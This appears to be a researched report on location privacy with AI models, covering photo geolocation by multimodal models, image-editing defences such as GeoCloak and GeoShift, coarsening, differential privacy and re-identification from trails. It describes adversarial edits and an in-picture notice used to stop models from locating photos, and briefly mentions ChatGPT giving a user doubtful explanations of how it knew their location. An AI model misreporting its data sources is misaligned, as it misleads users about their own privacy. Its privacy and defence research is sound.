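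An assistant that remembers where its user lives could plausibly reveal this to other people without stating it, for example by proposing a meeting time that fits one particular train. Huang and colleagues didn't test location, but they tested whether an assistant would reveal other sensitive facts held in memory while answering routine messages, such as hotel bookings. Three leading models almost never stated those facts when told to protect privacy, yet a second model could still infer them in 16 to 25% of the test cases when it had three guesses and saw up to five replies.

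## Attack studies that infer location from photographs

The same kind of attack works on photographs, and deleting the coordinates from a photograph's metadata does little to prevent it because the visible clues remain. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by falsifying the location metadata in its test photographs. OpenAI's o3 named the right city for 27% of them both before and after the change.

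Skilled people could always work out by hand where a photo was taken, and researchers had built specialized programs for it. In April 2025, the public noticed that chatbots could do it too, when it became popular to ask ChatGPT to name the place in a photo. Anyone with an account could try it. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) recounts press reports that o3 and Google's Gemini could name the city, and sometimes the exact venue, within seconds from shop signs and façades in ordinary social-media pictures.

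### How a model combines visual clues

*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred where one photograph was taken. The words "KHUSUS INAP" and "KELUAR" in the picture suggested Indonesia or Malaysia. The name "GAMBIR" and the initials of the railway company KAI pointed to Gambir station in Jakarta, and the city's National Monument in the background was consistent with that location. As with the four posts from Nottingham, each clue ruled out places that the others had left open.

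Small details in a photograph reveal its location more precisely than broad features of the scene do. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons Gemini 3 Flash gave for correct placements. For pictures it placed within 1 km, the reasons included signs in 69% of cases, small street fixtures in 66%, buildings in 56% and roads in 55%. For pictures it placed only roughly, the reasons included the type of landscape in 80% of cases, plants and climate in 75% each, and terrain in 48%.

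In one example, the architecture and road markings suggested a wealthy American suburb. Three shop names then narrowed the location to a shopping district in Austin, Texas, that had all three. The model's answer also placed the photographer on an upper floor of a particular apartment building, which is a much more private fact than the city.

These percentages are based on the models' written explanations. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cautions that such explanations can leave out clues the model used.

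Wrong guesses tend to be far from the true location. In the test by Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 km but a mean error of 521 km, because a minority of guesses were on the wrong side of a country or an ocean. Zhang and Cheng suggest this happens because a model that recognizes, say, Spanish colonial architecture may guess Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but won't guess a random spot 200 km from Mexico City.

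### Three recent tests

GEO-Detective is an agent, a program in which a model chooses its own next steps and tools. It estimates how hard a picture is to locate, and can then crop the picture to telling details, reuse prompts that worked on similar pictures, or run a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photographs from Flickr, using o3 as the model. Added up across difficulty levels, their results show that it identified the right city for about 30% of the pictures, compared with 28% for o3 alone, and the right country for 54%, compared with 52%.

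The agent mainly made o3 answer more often. With the agent, o3 left 233 pictures as "unknown" instead of 358. It got about 100 more countries wrong and only about 21 more right. As with text, this trade-off suits some attackers better than others.

Shi and colleagues built GeoTrace, which has a model list the clues in a photograph without guessing the location, then narrow the location from country to street with the help of web searches. They tested it on 525 outdoor photographs, most of them from existing collections and 46 from their own group. Software removed pictures that resembled landmarks, and people then removed pictures that showed famous places or anything else that gave the location away. GeoTrace placed 25.7% of the pictures within 1 km with Gemini 3 Flash, and 17.0% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. Analyzing each picture cost less than 20 cents.

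The filter wasn't perfect. One picture the researchers use to illustrate their defence shows ships in San Diego with a sign that includes the words "tall ship of California". Some of the success may therefore come from reading place names, although a careless user's pictures would contain those too.

Before testing a defence in *GeoCloak*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well models could locate unprotected pictures. They took 1,779 pictures from four collections, excluded those dominated by a world-famous landmark, and gave the remaining pictures, about 1,060, to five models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, naming the right city for 51.3% of them when asked only for the location and the reasons for its answer.

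| | GEO-Detective | GeoTrace | GeoCloak, before any defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1,000 from Flickr | 525 outdoor pictures, landmarks removed | About 1,060, dominant landmarks removed |
| Model | o3 with extra tools | Gemini 3 Flash, working in stages with web search | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain question |
| Within 1 km | Not reported | 25.7% | 16.3% |
| Within 25 km | Not reported | 58.5% | 54.4% |
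| Right city | About 30% | Not reported | 51.3% |
| Right country | About 54% | Not reported | 86.3% |

GeoTrace's lead within 1 km probably owes more to its method than to its model. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini directly, it placed only 7.6% of the pictures within 1 km, less than half its share with GeoTrace. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect with GeoMiner, an older method that also lists clues first. GeoMiner raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share within 1 km from 16.1% to 30.2% but barely changed its share of correct cities (48.3% and 46.9%).

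### Landmarks, street views and snapshots

The choice of pictures can affect scores more than the choice of model. Several groups tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on different pictures, so comparing its scores shows how much the pictures matter, although the prompts also differed. Two of the rows below come from *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses pictures from videos in which people explain step by step how they located a photo.

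| Pictures | Study | Within 1 km | Within 20 or 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| From YouTube videos, mostly Europe and America | Qian and colleagues | 58.1% | 77.4% |
| Street-view panoramas of large cities | Zhang and Cheng | 49.0% | 81.7% |
| Dominated by a famous landmark | Wu and colleagues | 30.8% | 82.3% |
| Mixed, without such a landmark | Wu and colleagues | 16.1% | 55.2% |
| Street views from all over South Korea | Wang and colleagues | 15.9% | 42.2% |
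| From videos on Bilibili, mostly China | Qian and colleagues | 2.1% | 40.4% |

The panoramas are easy because each one shows the street in all four directions, and all of them come from within 10 km of the centre of one of the world's 1,000 largest cities. The Korean pictures include rural counties, and the models often guessed Seoul for pictures taken in other cities. The Chinese row uses only about 47 pictures, but the gap between it and the YouTube row is too large to be chance. The gap may reflect harder puzzles as well as weaker knowledge of China.

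None of these collections is a sample of the photographs people share. The closest is DoxBench, a set of 500 photographs from six Californian cities, made in 2025 to study the exposure of private locations. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on it and found that they usually named the city for less than 24% of the photographs. Wu and colleagues found that a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, named the city for 43.9% of a different set that had never been public. It named the city for only 30.9% of a well-known set of Flickr pictures, so recalling pictures from training can't be the main explanation for its success.

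People also rarely post a picture without words, so Wang and colleagues added captions in the style of social-media posts. An everyday caption hardly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but one that mentioned the place or its surroundings raised the share of photos it located within 1 km from 15.9% to 56.5%. The model could use the caption to identify the area and then the picture to find the street.

Standard benchmarks have also understated how well general-purpose models compare with specialized programs. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in four of five common benchmarks, most test pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data that the specialized programs learn from or search. Such a program can recognize a photographer's camera and habits instead of the place. When the researchers made sure that no photographer appeared in both the test and that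 data, the leading specialized program on one benchmark identified the correct country for 47% of pictures, down from 73%. The general-purpose models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol then ranked first and second on both benchmarks tested.

### Compared with people

Jay and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with humans, though their models date from 2024. They had a range of models guess the locations of 1,602 single street views, and eight volunteers with little or no practice guessed as well. The best model, OpenAI's o1, had a median error of 183 km, compared with 3,737 km for the volunteers, but it named the right city for only 14% of the pictures.

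They also let models request more views from the same spot. Within three guesses, the best of these models had a lower median error than the top division of players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people locate street views. The players' error came from an earlier study, so their locations may have been easier or harder than the models'. Zhang and Cheng describe another study in which o3 clearly outperformed non-experts on 50 private selfies.

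### What web search adds

Search helps when a picture contains something to search for, such as a shop name. Qian and colleagues gave models panoramas with few distinctive details and asked only for the country. Search lowered accuracy slightly on average, and by 13 points for GPT-4o. On the more detailed YouTube pictures, GPT-5 placed 63.5% within 1 km with search and 50.5% without it. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini directly, search raised its street-level accuracy from 7.6% to 11.1% but did not improve its accuracy at 25 km. Search seems most useful for narrowing a roughly known area to a street.

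Reverse image search is less reliable, because it also returns places that only look similar. In the GEO-Detective tests, it raised o3's city accuracy on difficult pictures from 9.7% to 12.3%, but lowered its country accuracy on moderately hard ones from 60.1% to 50.9%. Jay and colleagues found that results from Google Lens nearly doubled GPT-4o's median error, to 368 km. They also report that its country accuracy fell from 80% to 4%, which is hard to reconcile with a median error that small. The drop may reflect a fault in how the model filled in its answers.

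### Changing the picture before sharing it

Most work on protecting pictures has used adversarial perturbations, small changes to many pixels calculated to mislead image-recognition models. A person should hardly notice them. M-Attack makes a picture's features more like those of a different picture, while GeoShield mainly disrupts the regions that reveal the place.

GeoCloak mostly edits the location clues themselves. Wu and colleagues noticed that the most revealing detail is often one a viewer would overlook, such as a small floor sign in Khmer. One part of GeoCloak finds such clues and guesses the location. Another erases or replaces them, adds a misleading object, or uses a perturbation where a clue is too large to edit. The program undoes any edit that changes the picture too much and repeats the process until its own guess is wrong or it reaches 20 rounds.

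In an example from Rabat, GeoCloak replaced a Moroccan number plate with a French one, and the location guess moved to Casablanca. Two attempts to change a shop sign damaged the picture, so GeoCloak undid them. It then replaced a Moroccan sofa with a European one, and the guess moved to Oran in Algeria.

The table gives the share of pictures for which models still named the right city, and the average quality rating from two people who compared 100 originals with their altered versions.

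| Defence | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain question | Average of 11 combinations of model and method | Quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 41.2% | |
| M-Attack | 37.3% | 24.5% | 2.63 |
| GeoShield | 33.2% | 19.7% | 2.53 |
| GeoCloak | 13.8% | 9.9% | 4.43 |

The edits account for most of the reduction. On the Flickr pictures, the average fell from 24.1% to 5.1% with edits alone and to 15.4% with perturbations alone. Perturbations might have done better with a looser limit on visible damage, but the rivals' low ratings show that a looser limit can make the pictures rate worse.

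Shi and colleagues' GeoShift goes further by choosing one false location that suits the climate and landscape and editing about three details to fit it. It cut the share of pictures that GeoTrace, running on Gemini 3 Flash, placed within 1 km of the true location from 25.7% to 3.8%, and the share within 25 km from 58.5% to 12.0%. In a comparison using GPT-5-mini, just removing the clues lowered the share within 25 km from 48.4% to 44.0%, while GeoShift lowered it to 9.1%. After a sign is removed, the rest of the street still suggests the right city, so misleading the model requires contrary evidence.

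### What the edits cost

Cost is a minor obstacle. GeoCloak took a median of 8.3 minutes and $0.32 per picture, and GeoShift took under a minute and at most about $0.06.

A more serious drawback is that the edited picture is no longer accurate. In the San Diego example, GeoShift renamed a ship and replaced the American flag with an Australian one. Such changes may not matter in a holiday snapshot, but they would ruin a picture meant as evidence or for friends who know the place. Wu and colleagues also excluded pictures dominated by a famous landmark, reasoning that people who share those usually want to show where they are. Their results therefore don't cover people who want to share such a picture without revealing their location.

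Both programs can also disclose the location they are meant to hide. They need the original picture and its true location, and their main versions send the picture to Google's models. A user who wants to hide the location from strangers may accept this, but it makes no sense for someone who wants to hide it from the provider. Wu and colleagues also tested GeoCloak with open models that a user could run privately. With these models, it left 7.4% of cities identifiable on the Flickr pictures, compared with 4.0% for the main version.

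### Newer models and forewarned attackers

GeoCloak planned its edits with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then identified 9.5% of cities from the edited pictures. The edits also worked against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which identified 13.8%. That is encouraging, because edits remove or contradict evidence that any model would use, whereas a perturbation exploits weaknesses that a new model may not share. But neither group tested its defence on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-6.1 Sol. A published picture also doesn't change as models improve, so the edits have to work against future models too.

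An attacker who suspects editing does better. When Wu and colleagues told five models to look for manipulated or conflicting clues, the average share of correct cities rose from 11.1% to 15.9%. When Shi and colleagues allowed GPT-5-mini three guesses per picture, at least one was within 25 km for 27% of the protected pictures, compared with 9% for a single guess. Three guesses would have helped on unprotected pictures too, but a stalker able to check three cities could still use them.

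In 65% of GeoShift's failures, the attacking model detected contradictions between the clues and discarded the false ones. Several pictures from the same place make contradictions easier to detect, since separate edits may point to different false locations. Shi and colleagues propose giving all pictures of one place the same false location, but they haven't tested this.

### Refusals and vaguer answers

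Providers could protect people without any editing of photographs by having their models decline requests to locate them. Little documentation exists of what providers do. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes OpenAI as refusing geolocation requests with replies such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that." Tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that these refusals were inconsistent. Through OpenAI's developer interface, o3 refused 28.1% of requests that used GeoMiner's structured method, but none that simply asked for the location. GPT-5.4 refused neither kind, and the Gemini models almost never refused. The consumer apps may behave differently.

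A visible notice in the picture had a much stronger effect. When Zhang and colleagues added text such as "Geolocation of this image is prohibited", o3 answered "unknown" for 94% of the pictures, up from 33%, and their agent did so for 84%. This defense works only if the model follows the notice, and an attacker could crop the notice out.

A blanket refusal would also block harmless questions about a cathedral or a mountain. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) want a model's level of detail to depend on the scene, naming a public landmark exactly but staying vague about a private home. They tested four small open models against human judgments of how much each picture should reveal. Without any intervention, Qwen3.5-4B disclosed too much for 43.6% of the pictures. An instruction in the system prompt reduced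 this only to 41.7%. Adjusting the model's internal signals while it wrote reduced it to 30.7%, and further training reduced it to 13.2%, but the trained model was too vague for 22.6% of the pictures.

The rule depends only on the picture, so the owner of a house would get the same vague answer as a stranger. It also applies only to models that adopt it, so a stranger can give the same picture to an open model that has no such rule.

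## Giving the model a coarser location or none

A provider controls what its own software puts into the model's context, though it can't stop a stranger from giving someone's pictures to an open model. The software can give the model a less precise location than the one it has, share a location only when a request needs one, or share none at all.

Coarsening replaces a location with a larger area that contains it, such as a street address with its district, city or country. The simplest way is to cut decimal places from the coordinates. A latitude with two decimal places is precise to about 1.1 km, and with one, to about 11 km. But a square of fixed size may hold 20,000 people in a city and only the user's household in the countryside. A better method enlarges the area until it contains a chosen minimum number of people, who form the user's anonymity set.

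### Google's 1,000-user area

Before Google stores a location with someone's Gemini activity, it coarsens the location to an area larger than 3 square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. In a city, 3 square kilometres normally contain far more than 1,000 people, so the minimum area sets the limit. Where Google has only ten users per square kilometre, the area would have to grow to 100 square kilometres, a circle about 11 km across.

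Google's stated aim is that the area "does not identify you". The area alone doesn't, but the chat stored with it may contain other facts that narrow the set. If a fact fits a share $s_i$ of the people in an area with $k$ users, the expected number who fit all the facts is

$$k \cdot s_1 \cdot s_2 \cdots s_n$$

The shares in this example are invented:

| What an observer knows | Share of people it fits | People left |
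|---|---|---|
| The general area | | 1,000 |
| Works as a physiotherapist | 0.5% | 5 |
| Is in their forties | 20% | 1 |

Mentioning their age and their work as a physiotherapist, perhaps in a question about back pain at work, can narrow the user down from 1,000 people to about one on average. The user is certainly in the area, and with these shares there is a 37% chance that nobody else there fits both details. Multiplying the shares assumes that age and occupation are unrelated, and a large clinic nearby would raise the number of physiotherapists. To name the user, the observer would still need another source, such as a clinic's staff page.

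Requiring an area to contain a minimum number of people also doesn't hide what those people have in common. If a university campus fills most of the area, an observer learns that the user probably studies or works there, even without knowing who the user is.

Place names in the chat are a more direct problem, because Google coarsens the location data but not the text. If a reply gives the street of a nearby café, anyone reading the stored record would use that street instead of the general area to locate the user.

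### What the rule means for the live context

Google's rule for Gemini applies only to storage, so the record doesn't show how precise a location the model had when it wrote the reply. Two users could have the same general area in their records even though Gemini had exact coordinates for one and only a rough estimate for the other.

Google's rules for live searches suggest that coarsening isn't a general limit there either. When someone searches, Google always estimates a general area with the same two minimums. But it uses the precise location if the user has allowed that, and the exact home or work address if it estimates that the user is there. If Gemini's live context follows the same pattern, the 1,000-user area protects only people who have withheld a more precise location or for whom Google has none.

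Storing only a coarse location protects the user from people who see the record later, such as someone who breaks into the account. It can't prevent location leakage, because the model writes its reply before the software coarsens the location. If the model writes a story with the exact position in its context, the story could name the user's neighbourhood, and the saved chat would keep the name.

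Coarsening the live location would help with both, but how much it worsens the answer depends on the request. A weather forecast is the same across 3 square kilometres. When a user asks for the nearest café, the location could be off by nearly 2 km, the width of a circle of that area, which matters to someone on foot.

### "Precise geolocation" in California law

California's privacy law classifies locations by area alone. The definition, reprinted in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), covers data "derived from a device" that a business uses, or intends to use, to locate someone within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres). That circle covers almost exactly 1 square kilometre, a third of Google's minimum.

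The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Precise geolocation information* (2025) gives the same definition as existing law and notes that such data counts as sensitive. Consumers can therefore limit a business to the uses necessary for the service they expect. The statute allows regulations to change the threshold, but the definitions in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), in force since January 1, don't change it.

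Google's general area and a city are both too large to count as precise geolocation, but they can still be personal information, a broader category that includes geolocation data and internet addresses.

The legal threshold doesn't depend on how many people live in the area. A location accurate to 2 square kilometres of farmland isn't "precise" under the definition, even if only one family lives there. Google's minimum of 1,000 users covers this case. The definition also seems to exclude a street name that the user types into a chat, since that comes from the user and not the device.

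### Duck.ai's default and its optional city

Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's chat service, coarsens the user's location before sending a request to the model. According to DuckDuckGo's *What information does Duck.ai share with model providers?*, each request includes the date, the time zone and the preferred units. DuckDuckGo chooses the units by guessing the user's broad region from their IP address, which it doesn't save.

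DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai gives the model a city only if the user turns on "Use Approximate Location", which is off by default. DuckDuckGo then looks up the nearest city, adds it to the instructions it sends to the model provider, and discards both the guessed city and the IP address. The city is therefore in the model's context. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't say clearly whether their consumer assistants put the user's location there.

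Two of the models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, run on servers owned by the company Tinfoil, in a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed-off part of a computer that the computer's operator can't look into. The user's city can therefore be in these models' context without Tinfoil having access to it.

Duck.ai used to send the user's approximate city to the model without asking. Tech Issues Today's *Duck.ai privacy to be tightened further, says DuckDuckGo CEO* reports that a Reddit user posted a screenshot in which the assistant named their city and country. The user concluded that DuckDuckGo was passing internet addresses to OpenAI and that its privacy policy was "a lie". Gabriel Weinberg, the chief executive, replied that the company always removed the address but sent an approximate city so that answers about weather or local news would be useful. The screenshot fits his account,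 because software can look up the city for an address and pass on only the city. Weinberg promised a switch to turn this off, and in the current design it is off unless users turn it on.

Even the default fields protect some people better than others. Most time zones cover millions of people, but New Zealand's Chatham Islands, with fewer than 1,000 inhabitants, have their own time zone, 45 minutes ahead of the mainland.

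### Why a city name protects some users less

When one company's assistant uses another company's model, the model provider knows which service each request came from. DuckDuckGo says that requests from Duck.ai appear to come from DuckDuckGo rather than from individual users. If such a request also names a town, the anonymity set is the service's users in that town, a much smaller group than the town's residents.

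When Kagi, a small paid search engine with its own assistant, had a little over 50,000 users, a customer warned that the model provider might be able to work out who was asking if the user lived in a small town. Rough arithmetic supports the worry. If all 50,000 users lived in the United States and were spread evenly, there would be one for every 6,800 inhabitants, so a town of that size would have a single user on average. If they were spread evenly over the whole world, there would be one for every 160,000 people.

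A small service could adopt a rule like Google's and name a place only if enough of its own users live there. But if it has one user per 6,800 inhabitants, an area would need 6.8 million people, about the population of Massachusetts, to include 1,000 users. To offer the same protection as Google, a service of this size could usually name only a state or a country.

### When separate locations form a trail

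Several locations reveal much more about a person than a single location does. Suppose someone uses an assistant in Graz, Bolzano and Ghent in the same month. Each city has more than 100,000 inhabitants, but very few people will have been in all three that month.

The best-known study of this effect, *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) by de Montjoye and colleagues, used mobile-phone data. According to *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, four points were enough to distinguish the vast majority of people from one another. A trail can be unique in a dataset without anyone knowing whose it is, so a review, *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, overstates the result when it describes it as identifying users with 95% accuracy. To identify the person, an attacker must already know some of the places where that person was, and when.

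Being in a larger dataset does little to keep people from being singled out. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that in a dataset of 20 million people, four location points would single out at least 73% of them, and five would single out at least 90%. The researchers extrapolated these figures from data on up to a million people and assumed that links between particular individuals have a negligible effect, though couples and families who travel together would be harder to tell apart.

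Coarsening makes trails less distinctive. *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015) found that cutting decimal places from coordinates generally lowered the share of unique points. The study also suggests that some people's trails are so distinctive because their daily routines include personal places such as home and work, unlike the movements of taxis. But a series of locations needs far more coarsening than a single point to hide someone's identity. The trail from Graz to Ghent contains only city names but would still single out most travellers.

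A person's daily routine can be enough to identify them. The public-health review cites research by Zang and colleagues, which found that up to 35% of a network's users could be identified from the two phone towers they used most, probably those near home and work. This required knowing some users' home and work addresses. Someone who uses an assistant at home and at work produces a similar pair of locations.

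An assistant's log contains a series of one person's locations if it stores a location with each request and links the requests to that person. Gemini's saved activity does both, and Google keeps it for 18 months by default. Google deletes saved locations from its Search services history and Web & App Activity after 30 days, but it doesn't list Gemini's activity under that rule. Even 30 days is long enough to record a commute or a trip.

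Duck.ai makes it harder for model providers to trace a user's movements across chats. The providers don't receive the user's IP address, which could link one chat to the next, and DuckDuckGo says they have agreed to delete prompts and responses as soon as the model has replied. But if a traveller continues the same chat for a week and asks for the weather in each new town, the model's context may still contain all the towns at once.

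### Supplying a location only on request

Most requests don't depend on the user's location, so an app could leave it out of the context until a question requires it. The location tool in Claude's phone apps works this way. In a conversation about a short story, the model would have no reason to call the tool, so it would have no location to leak.

*Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* suggests how much this could help. With no location in the context, the models almost never named a given country when answering open-ended requests. How much a location tool would help depends on how often the model calls it unnecessarily, which the experiment didn't test.

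Coarsening the location probably wouldn't reduce leakage to the same extent, because the models in that experiment leaked a place even though they had only a country. Each leak would reveal less, but leaks wouldn't necessarily be less frequent.

A location tool keeps the user's location out of the context only until the model first calls it, because the result normally stays there. Software could remove the result once the model has answered. A follow-up such as "And tomorrow?" would then need another call, but that is a minor drawback.

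Col and Chan, who ran the experiment, note that companies sometimes hold location data for purposes such as logging, faster connections or regional safety rules. Software outside the model can handle all of these, so the location doesn't need to be in the model's context. When the software has no location, it should leave out the whole field, because models sometimes treat the placeholder "Unknown" as a place.

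An off switch leaves the decision to the user, but it works only if the service offers one and people know that they need it. In *Add option to disable automatic IP-based location inference*, a user of Kagi's map service reports that it estimated their location from their IP address, although they had not given their browser permission to share it. They confirmed this by switching a VPN on and off, which moved the estimate. The settings offered a more precise location but no way to turn the estimate off.

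Guido_Fraga, who got the campfire story set in the Outback, suggested that Gemini should use location only if the user opts in. Another suggestion was to give a general answer and then offer a version for the user's region. For a story, this seems better than an opt-in setting, since the user doesn't have to find the setting and sends at most one extra message. It would work badly for "Where's the nearest pharmacy?", where a general answer is useless.

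People can use these controls better if they know how a service got their location. Google Search shows the source at the bottom of its results page, with labels such as "From your device" and "From your internet address". A similar label in ChatGPT would have helped the British user who asked it how it knew their location and got a series of doubtful explanations.

### What gets worse without a location

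The cost of withholding a location depends on how local the question is.

| Request | Area the answer requires | Likely problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe or a temperature | Country | Ounces or Fahrenheit for a reader in Graz |
| An emergency number | Country | A number that works only in the United States |
| Tax or employment law | Country, sometimes a state | The rules of another country |
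| A weather forecast | City | A question back, or the wrong town |
| The nearest pharmacy | Street or neighbourhood | A question back, or a list for the whole city |

Errors about the law can be hard to notice, as when a model assumes American rules because the question is in English.

Errors about emergency numbers are the most dangerous. For *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, researchers at Wroclaw Medical University tested how mental-health chatbots responded to a user in crisis. Most of the chatbots gave American numbers when they had no further details about the user's location. Even after the researchers supplied the location, only just over half gave the right number, so missing information was only part of the problem.

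For several of these requests, the user's country is enough, and it is also the most reliable part of an IP lookup. When the user is on a mobile connection, an operator that gives the model only the country leaves out a city name that would often have been wrong.

Sometimes the model doesn't even need to know the user's country. Duck.ai sends the user's preferred units, which is enough to get a recipe right. An operator could similarly include the instruction "the emergency number is 112". This applies throughout the European Union, which has about 450 million people, and would be more useful in a crisis than the name of a small town.

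Software outside the model can also handle tasks that depend on the user's location. OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* explains that the company works with ThroughLine to provide helplines based on where the user is. A product can look up a helpline number and display it next to the reply without putting the location into the model's context, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether ChatGPT works this way.

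DuckDuckGo's search engine recovers some of the accuracy lost by sharing a vaguer location. In DuckDuckGo's *Duck Tales* (2026), an employee explains that the company adds noise to the user's location before sending it to partners such as Apple and TripAdvisor. The partners may return places that are too far away, and DuckDuckGo removes these without telling the partners why. An assistant could do something similar by letting the model list pharmacies across a city while the app on the phone sorts them by distance.

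### How search can bring the place back

Withholding a location from the system prompt doesn't help if another part of the product supplies it, as ChatGPT's search did for Willison even though he hadn't given it access to his location. A search engine may also infer a place from what the user did earlier. In Google's example, someone who searches for coffee shops in Chelsea and then for a nail salon may get nail salons in Chelsea. To return results faster, Google's website may also reuse the location a device sent on an earlier visit, which it keeps in a cookie for up to six hours. So someone who has just withdrawn permission or arrived in another town could still get results for the old location.

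An off switch meant to hide the user's location from the model has to cover the system prompt, the search tool's settings, memory and any location the search provider guesses on its own.

To prevent such guesses, a provider could send searches from its own servers without any location and have the model ask which town the user means. The user then decides for each request whether to name a place and how precisely. But the answer becomes ordinary text in the conversation, so rules that coarsen location data and settings that turn off location metadata don't apply to it.

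## Adding noise to coordinates: differential privacy for location

Coarsening always turns the same position into the same area, so two neighbours on either side of a boundary are placed in different areas. Software can instead move a position by a random distance before sharing it. If it draws that distance from a suitable probability distribution, the method satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the shared position can add to what an observer already knows.

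### From databases to one person

Differential privacy comes from the publication of statistics. Suppose a company publishes how many of its users asked about the weather in Graz last week. Someone who already knows about every user but one could work out from the exact count whether that last user asked. The company can prevent this by adding a small random number to the count. A randomized method $K$ is differentially private if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set of outputs $S$,

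$$\Pr[K(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D') \in S]$$

Here $e$ is about 2.718, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stricter privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

This works for a count because many people contribute to it and the noise is small by comparison. It works badly for a single user's location, because that location is the entire database. A report from Graz would have to look almost the same as a report from Tokyo, which would make it useless for a weather forecast.

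Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, solved this by making the strictness depend on distance. Their condition, for any two places $x$ and $x'$ at a distance $d(x,x')$, is

$$\Pr[K(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[K(x') \in S]$$

Now $\varepsilon$ is measured per unit of distance, so 0.1 per metre equals 100 per kilometre. To choose it, a designer picks a distance and the largest acceptable factor at that distance. A factor of 4 at 10 km gives $\varepsilon = \ln 4 / 10$, or 0.139 per km. That setting allows factors of 1.15 at 1 km, 2 at 5 km, 16 at 20 km and about a million at 100 km. An observer therefore learns the region but has trouble telling neighbouring places apart. If the observer thought two towns 10 km apart were equally likely, one report could raise the probability of either to at most 80%.

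The guarantee limits how much an observer learns from the reported location, but an observer with other information may still find the user. Andrés and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the user is at an airport but not which one. Any reported location accurate enough to reveal the city then reveals the airport too.

### Drawing a noisy location

The standard method is the planar Laplace mechanism, which picks a random point around the true location $x_0$. The probability density at a point $x$ is

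$$D_\varepsilon(x_0)(x) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\pi}\, e^{-\varepsilon\, d(x_0, x)}$$

The density is highest at the true location and falls off equally in all directions. Most draws still land some way off, because there is much more ground 10 km from a house than 100 m from it. To report a city, software can follow these steps:

1. Pick a direction at random, with every angle equally likely.
2. Pick a random number $p$ between 0 and 1, and find the distance $r$ for which $1 - (1 + \varepsilon r)\,e^{-\varepsilon r} = p$. Numerical libraries can solve this with the Lambert W function.
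3. Move from the true position by $r$ in the chosen direction.
4. Find the nearest city on a fixed, public list and report its name.

For the woman in Graz, $\varepsilon$ is 0.139 per km. If $p$ comes out as 0.9 and the direction is south, the noisy point is 28 km south of her flat. If the list includes the town of Leibnitz, that is the nearest entry, so the software reports it.

Andrés and colleagues point out that adding separate Laplace noise to the latitude and the longitude, though simpler, doesn't satisfy the condition for the same $\varepsilon$. That noise isn't equal in all directions.

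### Why snapping to a city is safe

The last step, snapping, uses only the noisy point and a public list. It has no access to the true location, so it can't reveal anything about it that the noisy point didn't already reveal. The mathematics is short. Let $R_c$ be the area in which city $c$ is the nearest one on the list. The probability of reporting $c$ is the total density over that area:

$$\Pr[c \mid x] = \int_{R_c} D_\varepsilon(x)(z)\,dz \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')} \int_{R_c} D_\varepsilon(x')(z)\,dz = e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[c \mid x']$$

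The inequality holds at every point $z$, so it also holds for the total. *On the Anonymization of Differentially Private Location Obfuscation* (2018) applies the same principle to a version that replaces noisy points outside a service's coverage area with a blank.

Snapping would not be safe if it depended on the true location. For example, software might redraw the noise whenever the noisy point fell in the wrong country. An observer who saw a reported town near the border would then know for certain which country the user was in. Snapping to a list of only the towns near the user would cause a similar problem.

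Computers also store numbers with limited precision, which slightly distorts the probabilities. Andrés and colleagues showed how to compensate with a little extra noise and found the amount negligible at the precision most software uses.

Snapping can even undo the noise. If Graz is the nearest listed city to every point within 15 km of the woman's flat, the software will report Graz about 62% of the time.

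### How far the noise moves people

The average displacement is $2/\varepsilon$. The table gives results before snapping for two settings, a stricter one for a city-level report and a looser one for finding places on foot.

| | Factor of 4 at 10 km | Factor of 4 at 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 0.139 per km | 6.93 per km |
| Half of reports fall within | 12.1 km | 242 m |
| Average displacement | 14.4 km | 289 m |
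| 95% of reports fall within | 34 km | 690 m |

In both settings, the average displacement is larger than the distance the designer wanted to protect. Requiring a factor of 2 instead of 4 at the same distance would double the average displacement.

### Thirty reports of one home

Noise protects a location much less well if the software draws new noise for every request. The errors point in random directions, so averaging the reports tends to cancel them out. The root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives more weight to large errors, is $\sqrt{6}/\varepsilon$ for one report and $\sqrt{6}/(\varepsilon\sqrt{n})$ for the average of $n$ reports.

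| Independent reports of the same home | Error of their average, at 0.139 per km |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7 km |
| 7 | 6.7 km |
| 30 | 3.2 km |
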